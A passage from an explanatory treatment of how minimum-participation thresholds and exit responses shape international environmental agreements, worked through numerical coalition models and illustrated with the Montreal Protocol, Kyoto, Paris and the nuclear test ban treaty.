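| 10 | 50 | 8 | 65.5 | No |

A group of five is stable because if one country left, a second would follow, and the first would end up outside a coalition of three. Likewise, a group of eight is stable because one departure would lead to two more. Eight members achieve 76% of the possible gain, and five achieve 35%. Members of these groups do everything that serves their joint interest, and nobody has to carry out a punishment because each later exit benefits the country that leaves.

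A full agreement still fails because only one more country would leave after the first. The calculation also counts only the final payoffs. If exits take years, the first country to leave a group of eight gets 51.5 while seven members remain, 39.5 while six remain, and 29.5 after that. An impatient government might accept that sequence. The reasoning doesn't explain why ten countries would form a group of eight instead of five or three, since if a single outsider joined a group of five, the group would shrink back to five.

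### Talks that can start again

In the basic participation game, if one party stays out, the treaty goes ahead with one fewer member, and there are no further negotiations. Kováč and Schmidt allowed the remaining participants to delay signing. In each period, the parties that have joined the talks either sign a permanent agreement, which ends the talks, or sign nothing and try again in the next period. No party restrains itself in the meantime.

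In the linear model with ten parties, a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 0.4, three parties sign if they can negotiate only once. If all ten sign, each gets 3.0 per period. If one stays away, the other nine can sign without it and get 2.6 each per period for good, or they can wait, getting nothing now and 3.0 each per period from the next round on. If δ is the weight that a party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's, waiting is better when 3.0δ is more than 2.6, or when δ is above about 0.87. If the parties are that patient, staying away would only delay the agreement, so the tenth party signs at once.

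In general, a coalition of k can form if

c/b ≤ k < c/b + 1/(1 − δ).

When the parties are patient (δ = 0.9), the upper limit in this example is 12.5, so every size from three to a full agreement of ten is possible. The outcome depends on what the parties expect. If they expect ten to sign in the next round, nine will wait rather than sign a smaller agreement now, but if they expect three, three will sign now.

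The threat of delay depends on the parties having no useful agreement to sign in the meantime. If the nine could sign a one-period agreement and then admit the tenth, they would, because they would get 2.6 during the wait instead of nothing. The absent party would get 3.6 in that period and 3.0 afterwards, more than it gets by signing at once. Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that such results are sensitive to whether the parties can sign short agreements and to how the model represents the talks about them. They suggest that real negotiations may be equally sensitive.

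Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, allowed short agreements and found another reason for a country to join. In their model, countries emit and invest in clean technology, and the signatories choose how long their treaty will last. The treaty limits emissions but does not cover investment. A country that has built a lot of clean capacity can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask more of it in the next negotiation. Each country therefore invests less as that negotiation approaches, which economists call the hold-up problem.

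If everyone who should sign does, the members choose a treaty with no end date, which avoids the hold-up problem. If one party stays away, the others choose between a permanent treaty without it and a treaty for a single period, after which it can join. Under the right conditions they choose the short one, and they all invest as little as they would with no treaty. The absent party would suffer from the extra emissions, and this prospect makes it sign, so the hold-up problem never occurs.

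*Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad's lecture-note version, gives exact limits on coalition size, which depend on δ and on x, the expense of clean technology relative to using less energy. With δ at 0.9, the largest possible coalition has 30 members if x is 0.5, 21 if x is 1, six if x is 1.5 and three if x is 3. When technology is expensive, countries rely on it less, so a fall in investment does little to punish a country that stays out. When it is very cheap, the fall hurts the remaining members so much that they prefer to sign a long treaty at once, which leaves the absent country unpunished. If every country signs, emissions and investment settle at the best levels for the group.

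At most three countries join if the treaty also regulates investment or if its length is fixed beforehand. Either provision removes the hold-up problem, which is the only thing in this model that discourages countries from staying out. Harstad concludes that closely monitoring and controlling green investment may be counterproductive, and that negotiators should settle the treaty's duration only after countries have committed to join.

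Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) showed that this result may hold under narrower conditions than it seems to. In their model, countries invest too little before a renegotiation in clean technology that takes a long time to build, but not in clean technology that is ready quickly. If the quick kind is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters and large coalitions cannot form. Battaglini and Harstad's model explains why countries join a treaty, but it also assumes, without explaining why, that they will respect their emission limits for as long as the treaty lasts.

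Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, assumed that countries cannot make lasting promises. Any member can abandon an agreement at the start of any period, and a single departure reopens the talks. Nobody knows in advance which agreement the new talks will produce or who will be in it. Members of a small agreement leave as soon as they can because they might be outsiders next time. Patient countries keep a large agreement once they have one. A successful treaty may therefore follow a series of short-lived failures.

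In Karp and Sakamoto's model, whether a full agreement can last depends on how likely countries think reopened talks are to produce a new one. With ten parties, b at 0.4, c at 1 and δ at 0.9, that chance must be between 30% and 75%. If it were below 30% and one party left, the nine remaining parties would rather keep their 2.6 each than reopen negotiations, so the party that left would face no consequence. If it were above 75%, a party could leave, collect 3.6 for one period, and count on a new full agreement soon afterwards. Karp and Sakamoto call the belief that cooperation is possible but not easy "sober optimism".

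How patient countries must be to sustain a large coalition depends on the model. In Karp and Sakamoto's model with 15 countries and quadratic costs, only coalitions of three form if the discount factor δ is below 0.588, and they break up and re-form every period. All 15 countries can stay in one coalition if δ is above 0.861.

In the linear model, Karp and Sakamoto's result reverses part of the paradox in the previous section, because larger benefits make full cooperation easier to sustain. A full agreement requires δ to be above 1 − b/c, which falls from 0.85 to 0.60 as b rises from 0.15 to 0.4. In Kováč and Schmidt's model, the same increase in b raises the required δ for ten parties from 0.70 to 0.87. The results differ because a different condition binds in each model. In Kováč and Schmidt's, the nine remaining parties must be willing to go without an agreement for a while, and they sacrifice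 more by doing so when b is larger. In Karp and Sakamoto's, a party weighs the gain from one period outside against the disruption that follows, and that gain, c − b, shrinks as b rises.

Small agreements remain possible in all of these models. The same rules and payoffs can lead to three parties signing or all of them, depending on what the parties expect of one another. Karp and Sakamoto think this helps explain why some environmental treaties have succeeded and others failed. They add that a pessimistic theory could help bring about the failures it predicts.

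### A cost of leaving

The small-coalition result depends on countries being able to leave an agreement without a large penalty. Grabisch and colleagues added a penalty for leaving to their four-country example, either a sum of money or damage to the leaver's reputation. A penalty of at least 1.424 makes the full agreement stable, because the unharmed country would gain 1.424 by leaving. Total emissions then fall to 11.25, compared with 14.40 under a treaty between two harmed countries.

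Pairs of harmed countries also remain stable, and the full agreement is hard to reach because the higher cost of leaving keeps members in without giving others a reason to join. In the model, countries join or leave one at a time, and moves that bring a larger gain are more likely. Even with the higher cost of leaving, all four countries end up signing only if the unharmed country happens to sign first, which has a probability of 19%. It would sign first only because the model treats any positive payoff as a reason to start a coalition. Once others have signed, it never gains by joining them. The third harmed country won't join a pair either, because it gets more by staying out.

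Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose the path to the full agreement, because the proceeds can be shared so that every country does at least as well as it would on its own. They don't say who imposes the cost of leaving. If that cost is a loss of reputation, other governments only have to think less of the country that left. If it is a payment or a trade penalty, they must be willing to collect or apply it, so the result again depends on whether their threat is credible.

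### More restraint or more names

The changes that enlarge effective coalitions all make a party worse off if it leaves, because of how the others respond. The remaining parties may delay signing, choose a shorter treaty or reopen the talks, or more of them may leave. These responses can support large coalitions whose members act fully in their joint interest, but they require patience and shared expectations, and some fail if the parties can make a useful interim deal. Modest targets also increase total restraint if they tighten when countries join and loosen when countries leave, and if members do not later raise them to the fully ambitious level.

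If costs flatten out, all the parties together can sustain an effective treaty, but a large coalition missing some of them may achieve almost nothing unless its members reach a natural limit such as zero emissions. Adding countries that suffer little from the problem, or lowering targets after everyone has signed, mostly increases membership rather than what the agreement achieves. If members would lose something by leaving, an effective agreement that already exists can survive, but that gives outsiders no reason to join.

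## What does a minimum-participation clause change?

A minimum-participation clause can give parties a reason to join an agreement, which a penalty for leaving does not. Under such a clause, the agreement binds nobody until a stated number, share or list of parties, called the threshold, has joined. *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) reports that Rutz (2001), in *Minimum participation rules and the effectiveness of multilateral environmental agreements*, analysed a database of international environmental treaties and found only a negligible number without such a clause.

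### One refusal stops everything

In the linear model with ten parties, a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 0.4, three parties sign if there is no clause. Each signatory gets 0.2 and each outsider 1.2. Now suppose the agreement sets a threshold of ten signatures. If all ten parties sign, each gets 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3.0. If one refuses, the agreement binds nobody. No party then restrains itself, since restraint would cost it 1 and bring it only 0.4, so everyone gets zero. Refusing therefore lowers a party's payoff by 3.0, whereas without the clause, leaving a group of ten would raise it by 0.6 because the other nine would still restrain themselves.

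The clause therefore makes each of the ten pivotal. The three signatories of the ordinary agreement were also pivotal, but only because two parties alone would not have found restraint worthwhile.

Signing is also never worse than refusing. If the other nine sign, a party gets 3.0 by signing and zero by refusing. If any of the nine refuses, the party gets zero either way, because its signature doesn't bind it. It therefore doesn't risk restraining itself while others free ride. Uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate often prevents states from acting together, and *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) treats such clauses as a response to that uncertainty.

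The clause has the same effect when countries choose how much to cut. In the previous section's ten-country example, a country that refuses to join gets 9.5 instead of 81.5 when the threshold is ten.

A party that refuses to sign loses only the restraint that depends on the agreement. Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, allowed for countries that would limit their emissions anyway out of self-interest. The more such countries there are, the less the others lose if the agreement fails. In the ten-party example, if eight of the other nine would restrain themselves regardless, a party could refuse and still get 3.2, more than the 3.0 it would get by signing.

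### Would nine parties hold back?

Suppose nine parties have signed and the tenth refuses. The nine can let the agreement lapse and get nothing, or they can drop the threshold and go ahead, which gives each of them 2.6. If they go ahead, the party that refused gets 3.6, so a party that expects them to go ahead will refuse.

The next party has the same incentive to refuse, since it would get 3.2 outside a group of eight and 2.6 inside a group of nine. If the parties lower the threshold after every refusal, the clause changes nothing and parties keep leaving until three remain. The threshold of ten holds only if the nine can bind themselves not to proceed without the tenth.

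Barrett raised the same objection to permanent punishments. In *Modesty Pays*, Finus (2004) dismissed models in which some countries commit to cooperate whatever their incentives, because such a commitment contradicts the idea of a self-enforcing agreement. Yet Finus welcomed minimum-participation clauses as a fruitful addition to the theory, mainly because they are common in practice. A clause also requires a commitment, but a weaker one, because the nine need only refrain from making a new deal.

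Kohnz defended the threat by pointing out that stable coalitions are small, so a failed agreement would leave the parties close to where they would be with no cooperation. The ten-party example partly supports this. If an ordinary agreement of three replaced the failed one, the party that refused would get at most 1.2. Even a replacement with seven members would give it only 2.8, less than the 3.0 it gave up. It gains by refusing only if eight or nine others go ahead. The nine therefore need to rule out only a later agreement of that size.

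A group of nine would break up under the ordinary stability test, but it might stay together if the parties are farsighted. In this example, groups of three, six and nine are farsightedly stable. If a party left the nine, others would follow until six remained, and the party that left first would end up with 2.4 instead of 2.6. If the nine foresaw this, they could go ahead without a threshold, and the party that first refused would keep its 3.6. Kohnz's defence therefore depends on how far ahead the parties look.

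Patient parties will hold back even without a promise to do so if they expect all ten to sign in the next round, as they do in Kováč and Schmidt's model of repeated talks.

Parties can also weaken a threshold openly by writing a fallback into the text. Gerber and colleagues modelled four parties with the same b and c as in the ten-party example. All four must join in the first round. If they don't, a second round requires only three. A full agreement gives each party 0.6, while the outsider to an agreement of three gets 1.2, so whoever expects to be that outsider refuses to join in the first round. When they restricted the equilibria to those in which at least one party has a strict reason for its choice at every stage, only the agreement of three in the second round remained.

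A lower fallback would do less harm in a larger group. With ten parties, a fallback to nine would give somebody a reason to refuse in the first round, but a fallback to five would not, because the outsiders would get 2.0 instead of the 3.0 they would get if all ten joined.

Legal procedure may make a threshold harder to abandon. The treaty banning nuclear test explosions cannot enter into force until certain named states join. Koplow (2017) proposed that willing states conclude a second agreement waiving this condition so that the ban could take effect among them. Koplow called the mechanism unusual and cumbersome but cited a precedent from 1994, when states revised the Law of the Sea Convention before it entered into force. The effort a waiver takes makes the threat not to proceed without the named states more believable, but the precedent gives a state that holds out some reason to doubt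 it.

The clause may also fail to deter withdrawal once the treaty is in force. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number that brought it into force, unless its text provides otherwise. A party could therefore sign as the tenth member, wait for the agreement to take effect and then lawfully withdraw, raising its payoff from 3.0 to 3.6 if the rest carry on. To keep every member pivotal, the text must make the agreement lapse when membership falls below the threshold, and the remaining members must again refrain from replacing it.

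### Thresholds below full participation

Gerber and colleagues solved the linear game for any threshold m at which m members benefit from restraint. If no party chooses at random, either exactly m parties join or the agreement does not take effect. With b at 0.4, the possible results are:

| Threshold | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9 |
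| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 27 |
| 10 | 3.0 | – | 30 |

With a threshold of seven, each of the seven signatories would lose 1.8 by leaving. An eighth party would lose 0.6 by joining, because the agreement takes effect without it. A threshold of three changes nothing, since three parties would have signed without the clause.

Outsiders always get exactly 1 more than signatories because they avoid the cost of restraint, so every party wants to be among the three that stay out. There are 120 ways to choose seven signatories from ten identical parties. If the parties decide in turn, the first three can refuse, as in the five-country game, but if they decide at the same time, too many may refuse for the agreement to take effect.

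The size of that risk depends on how the parties choose. If each signs with the same probability, and that probability leaves it indifferent between signing and refusing, then with a threshold of seven each party signs about 77% of the time. The agreement fails in 19% of cases, and each party's expected payoff is about 1.99. A threshold of ten offers each party 3.0, and because all ten must sign, none can benefit from staying out while the others cooperate.

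An agreement can also fail when no party is holding out to benefit as an outsider. If eight parties have signed and the threshold is ten, neither of the other two can bring the agreement into force alone, so neither gains by signing. With a threshold of seven, the same happens at five signatures or fewer. Gerber and colleagues regard such equilibria as inherently unstable because every party is indifferent between joining and refusing. If they require each party to have a single best choice, given what the others do, the only equilibrium left is the one with exactly as many members as the threshold requires. But an indifferent party has no reason to change its decision, so an agreement can still fail because parties expect it to.

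A lower threshold may also offend signatories who object to unequal results. Gerber and colleagues used a standard fairness model, in which a party's satisfaction falls as others get further ahead of it. In their four-party game with a threshold of three, each signatory gains only 0.2 and the outsider ends up 1 ahead. A party that dislikes being behind strongly enough would rather have no agreement, though it might join one that included all four. With ten parties and a threshold of seven, signatories would have less reason to refuse on this ground, because each gains 1.8 and the three outsiders are still only 1 ahead.

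### When some parties may never join

A threshold of ten makes sense only if all ten parties would gain from a full agreement. Kohnz studied countries that know how much they would lose by restraining themselves but not how much others would lose. If even the countries that would lose a lot from restraint still gain overall from full cooperation, and would otherwise pollute, the best threshold is every country. If some countries would lose more from restraint than they could gain from full cooperation, they never ratify, and requiring every country to ratify lets any one of them block the agreement. The best threshold is then the lowest one at which every willing country still ratifies.

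The ten-party example shows why a lower threshold can help, and why it cannot go too low. If all ten parties fully restrain themselves, each receives a benefit of 4 before costs. Suppose each party has a 10% chance of facing a cost above 4, and otherwise faces a cost of 1. An agreement with a threshold of ten takes effect only if no party has the high cost, which happens in 35% of cases. Lowering the threshold to nine raises the chance of taking effect to 74% and the expected total gain from 10.5 to 20.9.

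If all the willing parties signed, an agreement with a threshold of eight would take effect in 93% of cases, but each party would expect to do better by not signing. There is a 17% chance that exactly seven others would sign, in which case a willing party would gain 2.2 by signing and bringing the agreement into force. There is a 77% chance that at least eight others would sign, in which case it would lose 0.6 by signing too. Its expected gain is 0.38 and its expected loss is 0.46. With a threshold of nine, the expected gain is 1.01 and the expected loss is 0.23, so all the willing parties sign.

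Kohnz assumed in this case that countries ratify at the same time. If they instead ratify one after another and can see earlier decisions, a willing country may learn that the threshold is already secure and stay out. Kohnz found that this lowers the expected total gain. Public announcements of who has ratified can therefore discourage later ratifications, even though they reassure parties that the agreement will succeed.

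The best threshold also depends on how costs and benefits vary among countries. Kohnz found that as the total number of countries grows, the required number of participants rises but the required share falls. In earlier simulations by Black, Levi and de Meza, the best share hardly changed with the number of countries, but it depended on how benefits were distributed among them. Kohnz attributed the difference to the earlier paper's assumption that countries vary along a continuous scale instead of falling into two types.

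### Who chooses the threshold?

Rutz took the threshold as given and showed that it could overcome free riding in a two-stage participation game. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, added a first stage in which countries choose the threshold, which is the number of members the treaty needs. Each country then decides whether to sign, and finally countries set their emissions or other policies. In the model, some countries stay outside the treaty, and the treaty's membership depends on the threshold.

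Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice wanted to explain why countries that do not intend to sign an agreement still agree to a clause that limits free riding. An outsider may benefit from the clause as much as a signatory does, because the clause stops other parties from free riding while the outsider still can. In the ten-party example, an outsider gets 1.2 without a clause and 3.6 with a threshold of nine.

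*Supporting Environmental Agreements under Asymmetry and Minimum Participation Rule* (Li, Fujita and Zhang, 2024) uses a voting procedure from earlier models to compare thresholds when parties don't know whether they will sign. Every party must approve a threshold, and a party approves if its worst payoff under the clause is at least as high as its best payoff without one. The parties then choose the approved threshold with the highest expected payoff.

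In the ten-party example, the best payoff without a clause is 1.2, which goes to outsiders. A signatory gets 1.4 with a threshold of six but only 1.0 with a threshold of five, so all ten parties would approve any threshold from six to ten. If each party is equally likely to end up in any role, its expected payoff is 0.3 times the threshold. This is 2.7 for a threshold of nine and 3.0 for ten, so all ten parties vote for ten.

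The vote depends on a rule that somebody must have chosen. Gerber and colleagues ask why the countries wouldn't also choose whether to decide by unanimous vote, and they note that one could add such stages without end. Assuming unanimity also makes the result easier to obtain, because a party that votes no leaves the group with no clause, and this threat has the same weakness as the threshold.

A party with bargaining power may want a lower threshold. In *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014) allowed countries to differ and found that requiring full participation would be efficient, but that in some equilibria at least one country secures a threshold that lets it stay out. In the ten-party example, suppose one party can convince the rest that it will never sign. The others accept a threshold of nine because it gives them 2.6 each, far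 more than they would get from the ordinary three-party agreement. Compared with a full agreement, they each lose 0.4 and the party that stays out gains 0.6.

This result depends on which side can make its refusal believable. If the other nine could convince the tenth country that they would never proceed without it, it would sign and receive 3.0. Both sides prefer an agreement to none, but each wants the other to give way. A country with little bargaining power has reason to prefer a high threshold, since it is unlikely to negotiate a place outside the agreement.

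Harstad (2006), in *Flexible Integration?*, compared two ways for a club such as the European Union to organise a new joint policy. Under flexible cooperation, each member can choose to take part only if it benefits, which leads to free riding when outsiders also gain. Rigid cooperation removes that choice. Harstad found flexible cooperation better when members differ greatly and the effects on outsiders are small, but concluded that clubs choose the rigid form too often.

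In the working-paper version, *Flexible Integration*, the best rule that treats members alike combines two thresholds. The policy starts only if a minimum number of members want to take part, and if the number who want to exceeds a second threshold, the unwilling must join too. A club with courts and existing obligations may be able to impose the second threshold, but sovereign states negotiating a new treaty can use only the first unless they can make unwilling states better off by joining.

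### Numbers, shares and names

Parties that differ in size must also decide what the threshold measures. Suppose that one of ten parties accounts for 30% of the activity that the agreement limits, another for 20%, and the remaining eight for 6.25% each. Different thresholds then give different parties the power to block the agreement:

| The agreement takes effect when | Parties that can block it alone | Smallest share it could cover |
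|---|---|---|
| All ten have joined | Every party | 100% |
| Any eight have joined | None | 50% |
| Members account for 75% | The largest | 75% |
| The two largest have joined | The two largest | 50% |
| Eight have joined and account for 75% | The largest | 80% |

A threshold based on the number of parties counts a small party's signature the same as the largest party's. Any eight parties can meet a threshold of eight, but if exactly eight have signed, the withdrawal of any one would take the count below it. The eight small parties could meet the threshold alone and leave half of the activity unrestrained.

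A threshold based on share can prevent this. A party can block the agreement alone if its share is larger than the total share allowed to stay outside. With a 75% threshold, the party with 30% can do this but the one with 20% can't. Small parties may still be pivotal, depending on who else signs. If both large parties join, four small ones are enough to reach the threshold, and each of the six signatories is pivotal. If the party with 20% stays out, the largest party and all eight small ones must sign.

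Negotiators must also agree on how to measure participation. The Kyoto Protocol required both a number of countries and a share of emissions in a past year. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag's model, as Li and colleagues describe it, instead adds up the cuts that member countries would have made without an agreement. The choice of measure can matter as much as the percentage, because it affects which countries' signatures count most.

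A clause that requires a named party to join makes that party pivotal, whatever its size and however many others join. The party is named so that it can't stay outside while the others carry out the agreement. But if it prefers no agreement, it can block it for everyone and lose nothing. Even a willing party can demand concessions, because no other party can take its place. A threshold by number is easier to meet because another party can replace one that refuses, but this also lets a party refuse with less risk of preventing the agreement.

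A treaty can set more than one condition for entering into force. *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre*, a draft from the UN's trade-law commission (UNCITRAL), requires both a minimum number of parties and a minimum total of financial contributions. It leaves open whether a certain number of parties must come from each group of members. Under such a quota, one party's decision can determine whether its group has enough members, even if the overall number is secure. Each added condition rules out one kind of ineffective agreement, but it also adds a way for the talks to fail.

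A participation threshold can apply to the parties that pay for restraint instead of those that restrain themselves. Li and colleagues modelled rich countries, which they called supporters, that stay outside the agreement and pay all the others to join it. If fewer supporters than the threshold agree to pay, nobody pays. In simulations, greater differences in how much countries benefited from pollution cuts led to fewer supporters and a larger agreement, while differences in the cost of cuts hardly affected the agreement's size.

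Three supporters would be enough in the linear example. Each of the seven other parties needs 0.6 to stay in the agreement, which comes to 1.4 per supporter. Each supporter gains 2.8 from the seven parties' restraint, so it keeps 1.4 after paying, compared with at most 1.2 without the scheme. If one supporter withdrew and joined the agreement instead, the remaining two would each have to pay 2.4 to keep eight members in and would be left with only 0.8. They would get 1.2 as outsiders to the ordinary agreement of three, so they would have a reason to let the scheme collapse.

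This makes the threat more credible than the one behind a threshold of ten, where the remaining nine would gain by not carrying it out. The scheme instead depends on the supporters paying what they promised. Li and colleagues expect concern for reputation to make rich countries pay. Finus had doubted that reputation is strong enough, citing the American withdrawal from Kyoto. He also noted large backlogs of payments under the treaties on ozone and biological diversity.

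## How have participation thresholds worked in treaties?

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the treaty banning nuclear tests each set a threshold, but they measure participation differently. In all four, a government that has signed but not ratified does not count as having joined.

| Treaty | Takes effect when | Who could block it alone | Time from adoption to entry into force |
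|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 parties with two-thirds of 1986 consumption have ratified | Any party with more than a third of consumption | 15 months |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | All 44 named states have ratified | Each of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties have ratified, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions | Nobody at first, later Russia | 7 years and 2 months |
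| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions have ratified | Nobody | Under 11 months |

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy ozone. Under *Article 16* of the treaty, as published by the UN Environment Programme, it would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. If they had not met these conditions by then, it would take effect 90 days after they did. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, according to a footnote in the copy of the treaty on Qanoon.om, an Omani legal website.

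Eleven countries that consumed little could have met the requirement for eleven ratifications, so the required share of consumption mattered more. Because of it, a government that ratified knew that the limits would bind it only if they also covered most of the world market.

The protocol also restricted trade with outsiders. UNEP's *Article 4*, in its original 1987 wording, required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from outsiders within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined under the treaty's special terms could no longer export the chemicals to outsiders. The parties were to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and those that did not object to the list were to ban imports of these products from outsiders. Within five years, the parties were to decide whether it was feasible to ban imports of goods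 made with the chemicals but not containing them.

A country outside the protocol could escape the import bans if the parties found that it fully complied with the controls and had submitted data to prove it. The restrictions therefore penalised countries for producing and using the chemicals freely, not simply for staying out. A country that complied without joining would still bear the cost of compliance, so it would gain little by refusing to ratify.

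The timing helps to separate the effect of the clause from that of the trade restrictions. The clause could influence a government only until 1 January 1989, because after that date the protocol was in force whether or not another country joined. The trade restrictions began to apply at about that time, and they cost outsiders more as membership grew, because each new member closed another market to them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

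But if Barrett was right that the industrial countries would have wanted a ban anyway, the low cost of substitutes could explain much of the early participation without the threshold or the trade restrictions. In that case, the threshold may have reassured these countries about their competitors but wasn't needed to prevent free riding. Poorer countries had less reason to act alone, and the trade restrictions probably mattered more for them. Even for these countries, the effect of the restrictions is hard to isolate, because in 1990 the parties also agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs.

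The protocol's trade restrictions could serve two aims: drawing countries into the treaty and stopping producers from moving to countries outside it. Brack, in a chapter on the trade provisions, reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's fate

Kyoto's clause also combined a number and a share, but the share covered only industrialised countries' emissions. Under the text on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website, the protocol would enter into force 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. China's ratification could count towards the 55 countries but not towards the 55% of emissions.

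The first condition did little to secure restraint. According to the United Nations record of ratifications, the five countries that joined in 1998 were Fiji, Antigua and Barbuda, Tuvalu, El Salvador and the Maldives, and none of them had an emission ceiling. More than 55 countries had ratified by the end of May 2002, but the second condition was not met until more than two years later.

When governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, no country could block it alone. To enter into force, it needed ratification by countries with at least 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. A single country would have needed more than 45% to block it, and the largest emitter, the United States, had 36.1%. The US decision not to ratify gave Russia a veto that nobody had written into the treaty. The remaining countries had 63.9% of emissions, so they could lose only 8.9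 percentage points and still meet the threshold, and Russia had 17.4%.

The members of the European Union were together just as indispensable as Russia, but they ratified the Kyoto Protocol on 31 May 2002 and could no longer bargain by withholding ratification. Russia delayed and obtained concessions in two sets of talks.

The first came at Marrakech in November 2001, where governments were settling the protocol's detailed rules. Lyman (2001), in *Kyoto Negotiators Reach 11th-Hour Accord; Pact Ready for Ratification by Governments*, reported last-minute concessions to Japan and Russia after talks ran hours past their deadline. A country could count some of the carbon its forests absorbed towards its target. According to the environmental news service edie, delegates accepted Russia's demand for a forest allowance of 33 million tonnes of carbon a year, up from the 17 million agreed at Bonn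 a few months earlier. The extra 16 million tonnes equal about 59 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

The second concession concerned trade. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed to agree terms with the European Union. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, trace how the two negotiations became linked. At a summit in September 2002, Russia's prime minister promised to ratify the protocol in the very near future, while a deputy minister complained that Russia had no economic interest in it. A year later President Putin declined to set a date. In January 2004 a European commissioner told German members of parliament that Russia seemed to want easier terms for joining the WTO in return for ratifying.

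The EU and Russia concluded their trade deal on 21 May 2004. Putin said that the EU had made concessions, that this would affect Russia's attitude to Kyoto, and that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia notified the UN of its ratification on 18 November, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005.

Some of the final concessions might have come without the veto, so its effect is less certain than the sequence of events suggests. Business Recorder (2004) reported that the trade talks had begun six years earlier with 160 areas of disagreement and that only three or four remained just before the summit.

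Russia also stood to gain if the protocol took effect. Its emissions were capped at their 1990 level, but its economy had since collapsed, and in 1999 its emissions were 38% below the cap. It could sell the unused quota to other countries only if the protocol was in force. Even so, it could bargain as if it were indifferent. Putin's economic adviser claimed that Kyoto would doom Russia to poverty, and Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think this extremely hostile stance was, in all likelihood, part of a strategy to win concessions.

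So the clause brought in a large emitter that did not have to cut its emissions. Russia's ratification made the other members' ceilings binding, which was a gain. But countries that bought Russia's unused quota could emit more, while Russia emitted no less than it would have anyway. The larger forest allowance added to the quota Russia could sell.

### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement kept the two figures of 55 but changed what the second one measured. According to *Paris Agreement*, the UN climate convention secretariat's page on ratification, the agreement would take effect thirty days after at least 55 parties to the convention, accounting for at least an estimated 55% of total global greenhouse gas emissions, had ratified it. Because the total included every country's emissions, no country came near the 45% needed to block the agreement alone.

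Governments passed the Paris Agreement's participation threshold on 5 October 2016, less than ten months after they adopted the text. Eleven parties ratified that day, which brought the total to 74 parties with 58.82% of emissions, according to Harvey (2016), in *11 New Ratifications Trigger Paris Agreement Entry into Force*.

The clause deserves little credit for this speed. According to AMPEID's *Paris Agreement*, members are expected to meet contributions they set themselves and to make them more stringent every five years. A government can initially pledge what it already intends to do, in which case joining requires little extra of it and the threshold has little free riding to prevent. Kyoto's members accepted ceilings on their emissions, so a country could gain more by staying out.

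The threshold also did not protect the Paris Agreement against withdrawals once it was in force. When the United States left in January 2026, the agreement continued for the remaining members.

### A veto for each of 44 states

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* defines its participation threshold by a list of states rather than a number or share. Under Article XIV, it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 disarmament talks and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of nuclear power or research reactors.

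Carlson (2019), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, explains why negotiators rejected a simple number. Important states did not want the ban to take effect until every country able to test a nuclear weapon had ratified it, meaning the five recognised nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. The reactor criterion included all eight, but it produced a list of 44 states. Of these, 35 have no nuclear weapons and already belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which prohibits them from having any. Requiring them to ratify therefore added little restraint, while giving 35 more states a veto.

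With a list this long, it is unlikely that every state will ratify, even if each is willing. If each of the 44 had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10%. At 98% each, it would be 41%.

By July 2026, 179 states had ratified, but nine of the 44 had not, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that states set up to run the treaty. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which raised the number of missing states from eight in 2019 to nine.

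The states that have ratified cannot easily waive the list of states whose ratification is required. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIV* points out that Article XIV lets them hold conferences to speed up ratification, but gives those conferences no authority to waive the list. Carlson examined bypassing the missing states through a new treaty, an amendment, a formal waiver or an agreement to apply the whole ban provisionally. Each would politically require a consensus among the states that had ratified, which Carlson thought unlikely.

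During the negotiations, the United States proposed a more flexible rule. Once all five recognised nuclear powers had ratified, a majority of the ratifying states could call a conference to consider waiving the requirement for the rest. Britain did not support it. Carlson blames the lack of a waiver for the delay, but the US proposal would not have brought the treaty into force either, because the United States and China have never ratified. It would have removed the vetoes of states such as Egypt and Iran but kept those of the five nuclear powers, which mattered most to the negotiators.

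Nuclear tests have become rare even though the treaty has not entered into force. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty's monitoring network already has 307 of its planned 337 facilities in operation, and it detected all six North Korean tests.

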